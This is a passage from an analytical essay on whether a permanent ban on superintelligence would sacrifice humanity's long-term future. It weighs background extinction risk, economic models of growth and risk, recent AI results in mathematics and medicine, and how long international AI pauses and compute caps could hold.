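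Wiser collective decisions are a different sort of good. Bostrom hopes that an aligned superintelligence would advise people on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help them avoid wars, and counter new bioweapons. People have made some progress on their own, such as abolishing legal slavery, and no physical limit prevents them from making more. But they can lose that progress, because good judgement can't be written down and kept like a vaccine formula. Each generation has to learn it for itself, and a million years would give people many chances to forget it. Superintelligent advice might not fix this either, because people can ignore good advice, as governments did with many of the warnings about pandemics before 2020.

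New kinds of minds are the one good for which superintelligence may be necessary in every sense. If only minds far beyond ours can have the best experiences, humanity can't produce those experiences without creating such minds, however long it waits. But much of the case for an astronomical future relies on the estimate of 10<sup>52</sup> lives, which assumes that each mind needs about as much computing power as a human brain and doesn't assume that any of them is exceptionally intelligent.

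### If ideas run out, or people do

"Enough time" helps only if research keeps going, and economists have found two reasons to doubt that it will.

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth that research produces with the number of researchers producing it. Doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found that research effort across the American economy has to double about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

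A simple version of their model shows what this could mean over long periods. Let knowledge be 1 today, measured by how much it lets each person produce. Suppose that it now grows at a rate g of 1% a year, and that growth slows as knowledge accumulates, by an amount that depends on a number β. If the number of researchers stays constant, then after t years

knowledge = (1 + βgt)<sup>1/β</sup>

Their figures for the whole economy imply that β is about 3.

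| Years from now | Knowledge with today's number of researchers | With a thousand times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 31 |
| 1 million | 31 | 311 |
| 1 billion | 311 | 3,107 |

These numbers are surprisingly small. Income per person in the United States has grown roughly twentyfold since 1800, so if the pattern held, a million years of research would achieve only somewhat more than the past two centuries did. A pattern measured over a few decades can't be trusted to hold for a million years, but it is a good reason not to assume that time alone will bring people to maturity.

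Still, a world 31 times as rich could match the whole of today's economy in spending on space settlement with only about 3% of its income. In the table, having a thousand times as many researchers also achieves almost exactly as much as waiting a thousand times as long. If that is right, and if human minds can understand whatever a superintelligence could, as Deutsch believes, then humanity could reach a good long-term future without superintelligence, but more slowly.

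A falling population would change this. In "The End of Economic Growth?" (2022), Jones studies what happens if families keep having fewer than about two children on average, as they already do in more than half of the world's countries. If the population shrinks at a steady rate, people will only ever do a finite amount of research, so knowledge levels off. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet". In the paper's simple model, knowledge ends up only about 59% above today's level if the population falls by 1% a year, and never quite doubles if it falls by 0.5% a year. At 1% a year, fewer than 400,000 people would be left in a thousand years.

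A steady decline lasting a thousand years is a strong assumption. Groups that have large families would make up a growing share of the population, governments might learn to make parenthood easier, and a cure for ageing would nearly stop people from dying. Jones warns, though, that a society that waits too long to change course may be unable to recover even with the best policy. The more important objection is that Jones assumes all researchers are human. If AI can do research, the amount of research doesn't have to fall with the population.

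### What AI short of superintelligence has already done

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, which is probably more Lean code than humans had ever written. Dozens of people compiled it within a day and ran several independent checkers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

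The newsletter writer Leo Torres writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Written versions of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. People with AI tools may therefore learn that something is true long before they understand why, which would slow any further progress that depends on human understanding.

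Four days after Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI released a proof about matrix multiplication, one of the most common operations in computing. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in the obvious way takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how mathematicians lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI's AI-generated work lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI released a proof, with the exponent formalised in Lean, that the exponent cannot go lower. Human mathematicians soon found their own proofs of the October result, and Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended it to every number system that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

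A proven limit applies to a superintelligence too, since no mind can find a method that mathematics rules out. In this one narrow case, AI well short of superintelligence was enough to find both the lowest exponent and a proof that no method can beat it. Some areas of technology won't have a limit that is so easy to reach, and Maier notes that the result doesn't change practical computing, because it describes how the work grows for enormous grids. But anyone who claims that only a superintelligence can reach the limits of technology now has to explain which limits they mean.

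Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a proof cheaply and immediately, whereas a new medicine has to be tested in people. One of the best documented cases of AI drug discovery is rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and is often fatal. The paper *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how AI identified both the protein to target and the molecule to inhibit it. It took about 18 months to get from choosing the protein to having a candidate ready for further testing. In a later mid-stage trial, which the review *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* summarises, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but a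 12-week trial can't show whether the drug helps people live longer.

As of October 2026, the US regulator had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The tracker also reports that about 70% of all drugs pass the first stage of testing, 33% of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of those pass the third, so only about 6% pass all three. AI drugs have done better than others in the first stage, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warns that the advantage may not last into later stages. Even if every AI drug passed the first stage, the overall rate would rise only to about 9%. The hard part is predicting what will work in a sick person, and today's AI has not yet been shown to do this much better than people can.

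Some of the best evidence that AI already helps patients comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,915 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each scan (described in more detail in The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 per thousand without it, or about 82 cancers against 93 (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, and it did, but it did not establish that AI was better. Although the result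 was published in 2026, the women joined in 2021 and 2022, so it is weak evidence of what current AI could do in medicine.

### Specialised tools or general agents

A ban could still allow specialised AI, such as programs that predict protein shapes or read scans. Such programs would not turn into superintelligence by themselves, since each does one kind of task. The question is how much they could achieve.

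Barnett doubts that they could achieve much, because medical and economic progress takes far more than clever research. For example, more money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have put an MRI scanner in every large hospital, since scanners also needed an industry that could liquefy helium in bulk, along with much else that nobody was developing for medical purposes. General agents could help build such industries, but Barnett thinks what makes them useful also makes them dangerous.

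This is a strong argument about speed, but a much weaker argument that people could never get there, because people did eventually build the helium industry. The mathematics of 2026 supports the argument in one respect, because Claude is a general model and not a specialised theorem prover. A ban that allowed only specialised tools might have prevented the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as well as superintelligence.

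Holding general AI near its present level would avoid that loss. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let people keep today's systems, which could do far more than they do now, because hospitals, factories and governments take years to learn how to use a new technology. Many copies of these systems could also keep research going if the human population fell. If the copies were equivalent to a thousand times today's number of researchers, then under the simple model, people would learn in a thousand years what would otherwise take a million.

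But today's AI may not be a full substitute for researchers. If it can only extend ideas that people already have, a thousand copies will mostly duplicate each other's work, and progress will still depend on the people guiding them. The evidence is mixed, since Alpöge guided AI for months while OpenAI used single prompts. General AI could also help people design its successors, so, unlike a protein-folding program, it leads towards superintelligence unless somebody prevents that use.

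The value of f therefore depends on when a ban begins. A permanent ban in 2023 would have left people with GPT-4, whereas one in December 2026 would leave them with systems that help prove the Riemann hypothesis. The later ban gives up less, but people must take more risk by developing AI until then.

### Smarter people

Humans could also become more intelligent. In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much parents could raise a child's IQ by creating several embryos and choosing the one with the most promising genes. If geneticists could read those genes accurately, choosing the best of ten embryos would add up to about 11 points, and the best of a hundred about 19. Choosing the best of ten in each of ten successive generations might add as many as 130 points.

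Ten generations take about 250 to 300 years, a tiny fraction of a billion years. However, the numbers are less reliable than they look. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, and there is no one to compare with a person who scores 230. The genes that raise scores today might stop helping, or do harm, in combinations that have never occurred naturally. And although brilliant people discover more than others do, it isn't clear that they would use their discoveries wisely.

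Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced people for a different purpose. Bostrom describes their proposal as a team of "genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would help the planet through the arrival of superintelligence. In the terms of the third section, they hope enhancement will lower p<sub>1</sub>, the risk of building superintelligence after a pause. Enhancement would lower f only if the pause became permanent and the supergeniuses worked on medicine and spaceflight instead.

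Enhanced people wouldn't count as superintelligence, because they aren't AI systems, but they would probably find it easier to build a superintelligent AI, with or without permission. They would also come too late to help many people alive today, since a child conceived in 2030 is unlikely to be doing original research before the 2050s.

### Copied brains

Whole-brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is not yet a working copy. But nobody has found a reason why whole-brain emulation should be impossible, and the difference in size looks manageable over thousands of years.

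*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives three reasons why brain emulation might be safer than AI, with a doubt about each. People understand how human minds behave, but not how edited ones would. Emulations might inherit human values, though a copy could be accurate enough to do a job before it was accurate enough to preserve the original person's values, and humans aren't always kind anyway. The transition might also be slower and easier to manage, but it isn't clear why it would be.

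Emulation could also produce superintelligence in two ways. Researchers who partly understood the brain might use what they had learned to build "neuromorphic" AI, which works somewhat like a brain but isn't a copy of any person's brain. Or they might succeed in making emulations, which could then build AI themselves. Bostrom expects this second transition to be less explosive than one that starts from ordinary humans, since the emulations would already be fast and numerous. He thinks emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but he isn't sure it would lower the combined risk of both transitions.

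A more basic problem with choosing emulations instead of superintelligence is that emulations could themselves amount to superintelligence. A copy of a good physicist running a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year's work in under nine hours, and its owner could make a million more copies. Superintelligence can be a group of AI systems as well as a single one, and a million fast physicists, engineers and strategists would surely qualify. A government could limit their speed and number. But the 10<sup>52</sup> lives depend on an enormous number of software minds, and the more of them a government allowed, the harder it would be to say that it had given up superintelligence.

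### How much each route lowers f

How much a route lowers f depends on which good it provides and on whose lives count. The table gives the value of f if a world without superintelligence had a 50% chance of one good and no chance of the other two. The last column uses Bostrom's figures of 40 and 1,400 years.

| An even chance of | If lives add up and software can be conscious | If lives add up and only biological beings can be conscious | If only people alive today count |
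|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400-year lives for people alive today | almost 100% | almost 100% | 49% |
| Biological humans throughout the reachable universe | almost 100% | 50% | 97% |
| Emulations throughout the reachable universe | 50% | almost 100% | 97% |

Each good lowers f a lot for one group and hardly at all for the others. Specialised AI would mostly help the people in the last column, by speeding up medicine, and the results so far don't suggest an even chance of 1,400-year lives. Enhanced humans would come too late for most of those people but might well settle the galaxies. General AI held near today's level could help with all three goods, so it is probably the most valuable thing a ban could leave alone. If such AI gave people an even chance of settling space and only biological lives counted, f would be 50%. The earlier pause that cuts the risk from 20% to 10% would then be worthwhile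 as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below 25%, instead of about 11%.

For someone who counts software lives, f stays close to 100% unless people can fill the universe with conscious software. A ban strict enough to prevent every kind of superintelligence would probably prevent that too.

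## How dangerous the world would be without superintelligence

The slower routes to a good future can work only if nothing else destroys humanity first. A world without superintelligence would still have nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and asteroids.

People face these background risks every year, but they would face the transition risk of building superintelligence only once. A family living below a cracked dam, with one dangerous mountain road out of the valley, faces both kinds of risk. They could die on the road the day they leave, but their total risk from the dam grows for as long as they stay.

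### How a small yearly risk adds up

If the yearly chance of catastrophe is b, the chance of surviving t years is about e<sup>−bt</sup>, and the expected future is 1/b years. At 0.1% a year, the expected future is 1,000 years, and people have a 90% chance of surviving a century, 37% of surviving a thousand years, and 0.005% of surviving ten thousand.

That is a millionth of the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable. A permanent ban that left this risk in place would forfeit nearly all of that time, even if superintelligence were valuable only for removing the risk. To expect even half of the billion years, people would have to keep the risk below about 1.6 in a billion per year.

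However, background risk raises f only if superintelligence would lower it. Suppose the yearly risk is b<sub>0</sub> without superintelligence and b<sub>1</sub> with it, and a year of human history is equally valuable either way. Then

**f = 1 − b<sub>1</sub>/b<sub>0</sub>**

If superintelligence cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.01%, f would be 90%. If it left the risk unchanged, humanity's future would be equally short with or without it, so f would be zero.

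The risk might also fall without superintelligence. If it starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, humanity has an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it halves only every thousand years, the chance is 24%. Humanity's chance of survival therefore depends as much on how fast the risk falls as on how high it is today.

### What the estimates are worth

Scientists know most about natural causes of extinction. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived at least 200,000 years to bound the yearly risk from these causes. If that risk were one in 14,000, the chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were one in 87,000, the chance of surviving this long would be about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than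 that too.

This method is much less informative about nuclear weapons, which have existed for only 81 years. By the same 10% standard, surviving those years is evidence only against a yearly risk above about 2.8%.

For risks that people create, researchers mostly have to rely on judgement. A 2022 tournament asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, to estimate such dangers and try to persuade each other. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for extinction through nuclear war, which the experts put at 0.55% and the superforecasters at 0.074%. Neither group has a track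 record on questions like these, and a correct forecast of extinction could never be verified.

In his book, Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over a century. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty and the risk from nuclear war at only one in a thousand. His nuclear estimate was low because he knew of no scientific account of how a war with current arsenals could kill everyone. He has since concluded that nuclear risk has risen, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war and he expects arsenals to grow again. The risk from climate change has fallen, because emissions are well below the worst projections and extreme warming looks less likely.

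The table converts these estimates into yearly rates and removes the part due to AI. For the tournament, it does this roughly, by subtracting each group's median for extinction caused by AI (3% and 0.38%) from its median total. The 0.1% figure comes from Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, which assumed it when weighing future costs.

| Source of the estimate | Yearly risk without AI | Expected future if the risk never fell |
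|---|---|---|
| Stern's assumption | 0.1% | 1,000 years |
| Ord | 0.08% | 1,300 years |
| Median expert | 0.04% | 2,600 years |
| Median superforecaster | 0.008% | 12,500 years |
| Natural causes only | probably below 0.0012% | probably over 87,000 years |

Estimates of human-made risk differ by more than a factor of ten, but even the superforecasters' figure would leave people with only about 12,500 years, or one eighty-thousandth of a billion years. The disagreement matters a great deal for planning this century, but it hardly changes f unless the risk falls.

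### The AI that a ban would leave behind

A ban on superintelligence would not remove the AI that people had already built. Anthropic classifies its models by how much they could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A "CB-1" model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A "CB-2" model could do the work of the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

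In 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same conclusion about Claude Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. In their system card, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and wrote that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic later judged that Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and allowed only vetted users direct access to it.

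A company is judging its own products here, and helping someone make a weapon is much less serious than causing human extinction. But the 2022 forecasts predate these models, and safeguards work only until somebody steals a model or builds a similar one without them. A later ban would leave people with more useful AI, but also with more dangerous AI to guard for as long as the ban lasted.

### The time of perils

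Most people who give high estimates of the risk don't expect the danger to last. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves, and that some perish while others learn restraint and "safely pass through the time of perils". The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is in such a period now, and that the risk will become very low if people get through it.

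Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on this hypothesis. He first supposes that every century has the same value v and the same risk R. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − R)/R

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If R is the risk per century and v is the value of one century, removing this century's risk entirely would raise the chance of surviving it by R. Surviving it is worth v/R, counting the century itself and everything that may follow. Multiplying the two gives v, so making this century perfectly safe is worth just one extra century, however dangerous the world is.

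The result is very different if the perils end. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 160 centuries. If the perils last for twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only about three, because humanity probably won't survive long enough to reach safety. In Thorstad's analogy, someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day for a weekend should do whatever she can to survive, but someone who faces the same chance every day for a year might do better to enjoy the time she has.

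Thorstad doubts that greater wisdom or better institutions will end the perils soon. For example, if humanity united, its government would care about everyone's safety instead of one nation's. For a government with 5% of the world's people, that would mean only twenty times as many people to protect, and China and India each have more than 15% already. Thorstad believes ending the perils would take a far larger change.

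In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under the control of something able to manage the risks. Supporters of superintelligence can therefore accept most of his argument. If only AI can end the perils, a permanent ban keeps people in danger until it kills them. If nothing can end them, the future will be short whatever people do, and a ban loses little by comparison.

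Readers who commented on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier presentation of the argument, questioned whether the risk would stay high. One pointed out that the risk must have been low for most of human history, so a return to a low level is not obviously more surprising than a permanent rise. Another replied that history fits permanent jumps and long oscillations equally well. A third argued that humanity will be harder to wipe out once people live too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. These arguments make it hard to be nearly certain that the risk will never fall, though they don't provide a reliable estimate.

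### Ending the perils without superintelligence

Some promising defences against pandemics don't need superintelligence. Ord describes metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as waste water, and could reveal a new virus before anyone has symptoms. Filters and germicidal ultraviolet light could clean the air in schools and offices. These technologies would work against unknown pathogens, require little from the public, and can't easily help an attacker. Vaccine development has also become much faster. Experts expected a Covid vaccine to take at least a couple of years, but researchers had several ready within a year.

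Whether governments will pay for such defences is less certain. Ord found Britain's spending on biodefence after Covid disappointingly weak, and America's even worse. Clean air also does not reduce the danger from nuclear weapons.

Economists have a more general reason for hope. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build a model around this idea, in which the yearly risk is

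constant × A<sup>α</sup> × x<sup>β</sup>

A is the level of technology, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep rather than give up for safety. Better technology makes the world more dangerous if x stays the same. But because β is larger than α, people can lower the risk by putting all their gains from new technology into safety.

At first, people in the model are too poor to sacrifice anything, and the risk rises. Later they sacrifice more and more, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with a theory that pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer.

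Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is above 1. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being if γ is 1, and half as much as the previous doubling if γ is 2. In one illustration, γ is 1.5, the risk is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of lasting survival.

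Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe inevitable in this model, because the risk never falls. But this result is about halting all technology together, so it is a weaker argument against relinquishing superintelligence than it may sound. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they aren't arguing against regulating risky technologies, and that the sacrifices represented by x can include banning dangerous ways of producing things. A ban on superintelligence that let medicine, energy and safety research continue could be one of the sacrifices that end the perils. The 2025 version of their paper sharpens the conclusion, finding that some growth usually minimises total risk when dangerous technologies already exist, but this still doesn't require growth in every technology.

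Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper for treating consumption as the source of the danger, when machine learning and biotechnology are dangerous because of what people know how to do. The newer model avoids this objection by tying risk to technology, but his other main objection still applies. In the model, risk falls because society allocates its resources well, but safety benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer the others to pay for it.

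### How much risk to take to escape the rest

Binder's 2021 model treats superintelligence as the way out and asks when people should use it. If it is aligned, it secures the future; if not, everyone dies; and a background catastrophe may happen while people wait. They should wait as long as the chance of success is growing, in proportional terms, by more than the yearly background risk. If safety work reduces the transition risk at a rate r, the time to build is when that risk has fallen to

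**b / (b + r)**

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work removes 10% of the transition risk each year, people should build superintelligence once the transition risk falls to about 1%. If it starts at 20%, that means waiting about 30 years. With the superforecasters' lower background risk, they should wait about 55 years, until the transition risk is below 0.1%. But if safety work stops making progress, people should build superintelligence immediately, however dangerous it is, because a background risk that never falls will eventually kill everyone.

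The economist Charles Jones asks how much danger would be worth accepting for higher incomes and longer lives. According to Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, people should keep using a dangerous AI until

**v(c*) = g/δ**

Here g is the yearly growth in consumption that the AI brings, δ is the yearly chance that it kills everyone, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and each consume about $40,000 a year, so v is now about 6.

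If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk is 10. People should keep using it until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, it takes 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, it takes four and a half years, consumption rises by 57%, and the chance of extinction is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is only 5, and people should never start.

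In a second version of the model, people face the danger once. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting:

| What the AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10%, and lives of 200 years instead of 100 | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When people are cautious enough (γ of 2 or more), even economic growth that made them infinitely wealthy would justify little risk, because money can improve a life only so much. Longer lives justify far more risk, since they don't run into the same limit. This supports Bostrom's emphasis on life extension.

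Jones assumes that nothing else threatens humanity with extinction. If people faced a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year that the AI would remove, the highest acceptable risk in the table's first row would rise from 4.9% to 9.6% when γ is 2. Removing the background risk matters more at the lower discount rate that Jones uses to represent concern for the long term, where the highest acceptable risk would rise from 2.4% to about 18%.

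These cutoffs apply to a choice between using the AI and never using it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma*, a summary and extension for non-economists, adds the option of such a pause. After a 2025 correction, the code's results show that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

### New dangers that might last

Superintelligence could make the world permanently more dangerous. Rival systems might go to war, or invent weapons faster than defences. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates about a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe related to human-level AI, and attributes half of that risk to dangers other than AI escaping human control, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse.

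Dangers that arise only while the world is adjusting count towards p<sub>0</sub> and p<sub>1</sub>. Lasting dangers reduce the benefit of building superintelligence. If a successful superintelligence left a constant risk of 0.01% a year, humanity could expect to survive another ten thousand years, and almost none of the 10<sup>52</sup> possible lives would begin.

Defenders can reply that there are probably only so many dangerous inventions to discover, that superintelligence would also discover the defences, and that no single war would destroy a civilisation spread over thousands of star systems. The last point is persuasive, but it applies equally to people who settled space without superintelligence. Superintelligence might also keep the peace by watching everyone, though surveillance on that scale would itself be dangerous. The largest estimates of the loss from a ban require the remaining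 risk to keep falling after superintelligence first makes the world safer.

### How far background risk raises f

Suppose superintelligence would end background risk for good. The table gives f on several views from earlier sections, depending on what would happen to the risk under a permanent ban. The row about settling space assumes that if people survive a thousand years, they have an even chance of settling space then, and that they are safe afterwards.

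| View | No background risk | 0.1% a year, halving every century | 0.1% a year forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year of humanity's survival on Earth counts equally | 0% | 13% | almost 100% |
| Value levels off, with K at 10<sup>15</sup> lives | 9% | 21% | almost 100% |
| Lives add up, with an even chance of settling space | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Only people alive today count, and superintelligence would give them 1,400 years | 97% | 97% | 97% |
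| The full cup, for a woman of thirty | about 0% | 2% | 2% |

Background risk makes the most difference to people who would be content with a long human future on Earth. The pause described earlier cuts the risk of superintelligence from 20% to 10%. If value levels off as in the second row and there is no background risk, this pause is worthwhile however likely it is to become permanent. If the background risk halves every century, the pause is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 88%. If the background risk never falls, the limit is about 11%, the same as for someone who adds up every life in the cosmos.

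People who want to stay on Earth therefore have a strong reason to care what else a ban would stop. If it also held back vaccines, disease surveillance or the wealth that pays for them, a risk that was falling could stop falling for good. The question matters little to someone who counts only people alive today, because a risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 4% over the 40 years those people have left.

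## Whether a ban could last forever

A ban on superintelligence loses most of the future only if nobody ever lifts or breaks it, and few political arrangements have lasted even a thousand years. In 2013 Bostrom argued that civilisation now sits in a fairly narrow band between the technology people need to survive and technological maturity, and that it is less likely to stay within that band the longer the period one considers. He was writing mainly about civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, but he said the point also applies to civilisations that plateau.

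Even if he is right, q, the chance that a halt becomes permanent, may not be close to zero over a billion years, because civilisation can also fall out of the bottom of the band. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in midair, which can hover for a while but crashes when its fuel runs out. A ban could end because people build superintelligence, or because a catastrophe leaves nobody to build it.

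### A one per cent chance every year

If a ban has a 1% chance of ending each year, it lasts a century on average, and its chance of surviving 1,000 years is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.004%. Its chance of surviving a million years is less than 1 in 10<sup>4000</sup>.

This reasoning fails if the yearly chance of the ban ending falls quickly enough. If that chance starts at 1% and halves every century, the ban has about a 24% chance of lasting forever, because nearly all the risk comes in the first few centuries. A slower decline isn't enough. If the chance starts at 1%, falls to 0.5% after 100 years and 0.1% after 900, and continues in that pattern, the ban has a 9% chance of lasting 1,000 years but only a 0.01% chance of lasting a million.

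Nobody knows which pattern a real ban would follow. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the chance of the ban ending would stay at 1% a year, but thinks there is a 5% chance that the regime enforcing it would become impossible to overthrow, perhaps through the surveillance and drugs that Bostrom mentions. Then q is at least 5%, however long the horizon. If the ban were still in force after 1,000 years, the people living under it should be 99.9% sure, given these odds, that the regime could not be overthrown. So q depends less on how long an ordinary ban would last than on how likely the regime is to become impossible to overthrow.

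### Why bans break down

A state that stops building AI has to worry about states that keep building it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt worldwide, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A ban can be stable even between rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to examine when stopping would be in each state's own interest. In the model, two states each choose whether to pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think losing control would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do. If they are less afraid of losing control and are nearly level, each races because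 it fears the other will win. In some intermediate cases, both would rather pause together than race, but neither dares to pause first. In others, the leader pauses and the state behind tries to overtake it.

In this model, a ban's survival depends on how bad states *think* a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs that this fear is growing. But after two centuries, people who had never seen a dangerous AI would have to keep the ban going. Successful safety research would also weaken the ban, since states would have less to fear from racing. That would be a good way for a ban to end, provided the research was as good as states believed.

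Even states that want to keep an agreement may become unable to. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both stop improving their AI, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so cheating gets faster. At first, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. After two years, it would need less than six months. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when there is less time to catch it, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it means the agreement never starts. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which would have to hold for 60 months.

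This model uses illustrative payoffs and treats being overtaken, even briefly, as a decisive loss. In Gan's example, a leader that observed a full 36-month pause while its rival cheated would fall behind, but would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts. The agreement weakens only because computing power keeps growing, so it could last much longer if the two countries also froze their stocks of chips.

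### How quickly better algorithms would undermine a ban

A limit on computing power also weakens as researchers find ways to do more with less. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Suppose that training a dangerous system would take 10<sup>27</sup> operations today. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup>, a thousand times less. If research continued at its present pace, the gap would close in

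ln 1,000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 years

and a run of a size that the treaty allows, under monitoring, could then produce the dangerous system. About five months later, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do it by running flat out for a year, and the treaty lets people keep that many chips outside monitored buildings.

The estimate is very uncertain. The yearly gain ranged from nothing to 50-fold, depending on which family of models Ho and colleagues used for calibration. At 50-fold, the gap would close in 21 months.

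This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They say research restrictions are normally a bad idea, but that without them ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. It is less clear how much the restrictions would slow progress, partly because researchers disagree about where past progress came from.

Earlier researchers estimated that better algorithms raised efficiency 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements on small models. Together with other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, their results explained a gain of less than 100-fold. They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more as models get bigger, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, much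 of the apparent progress in algorithms came from using more computing power, and a cap on computing power would slow it. But their experiments were far smaller than the runs the draft treaty would allow, so the cap might slow progress less than their results suggest.

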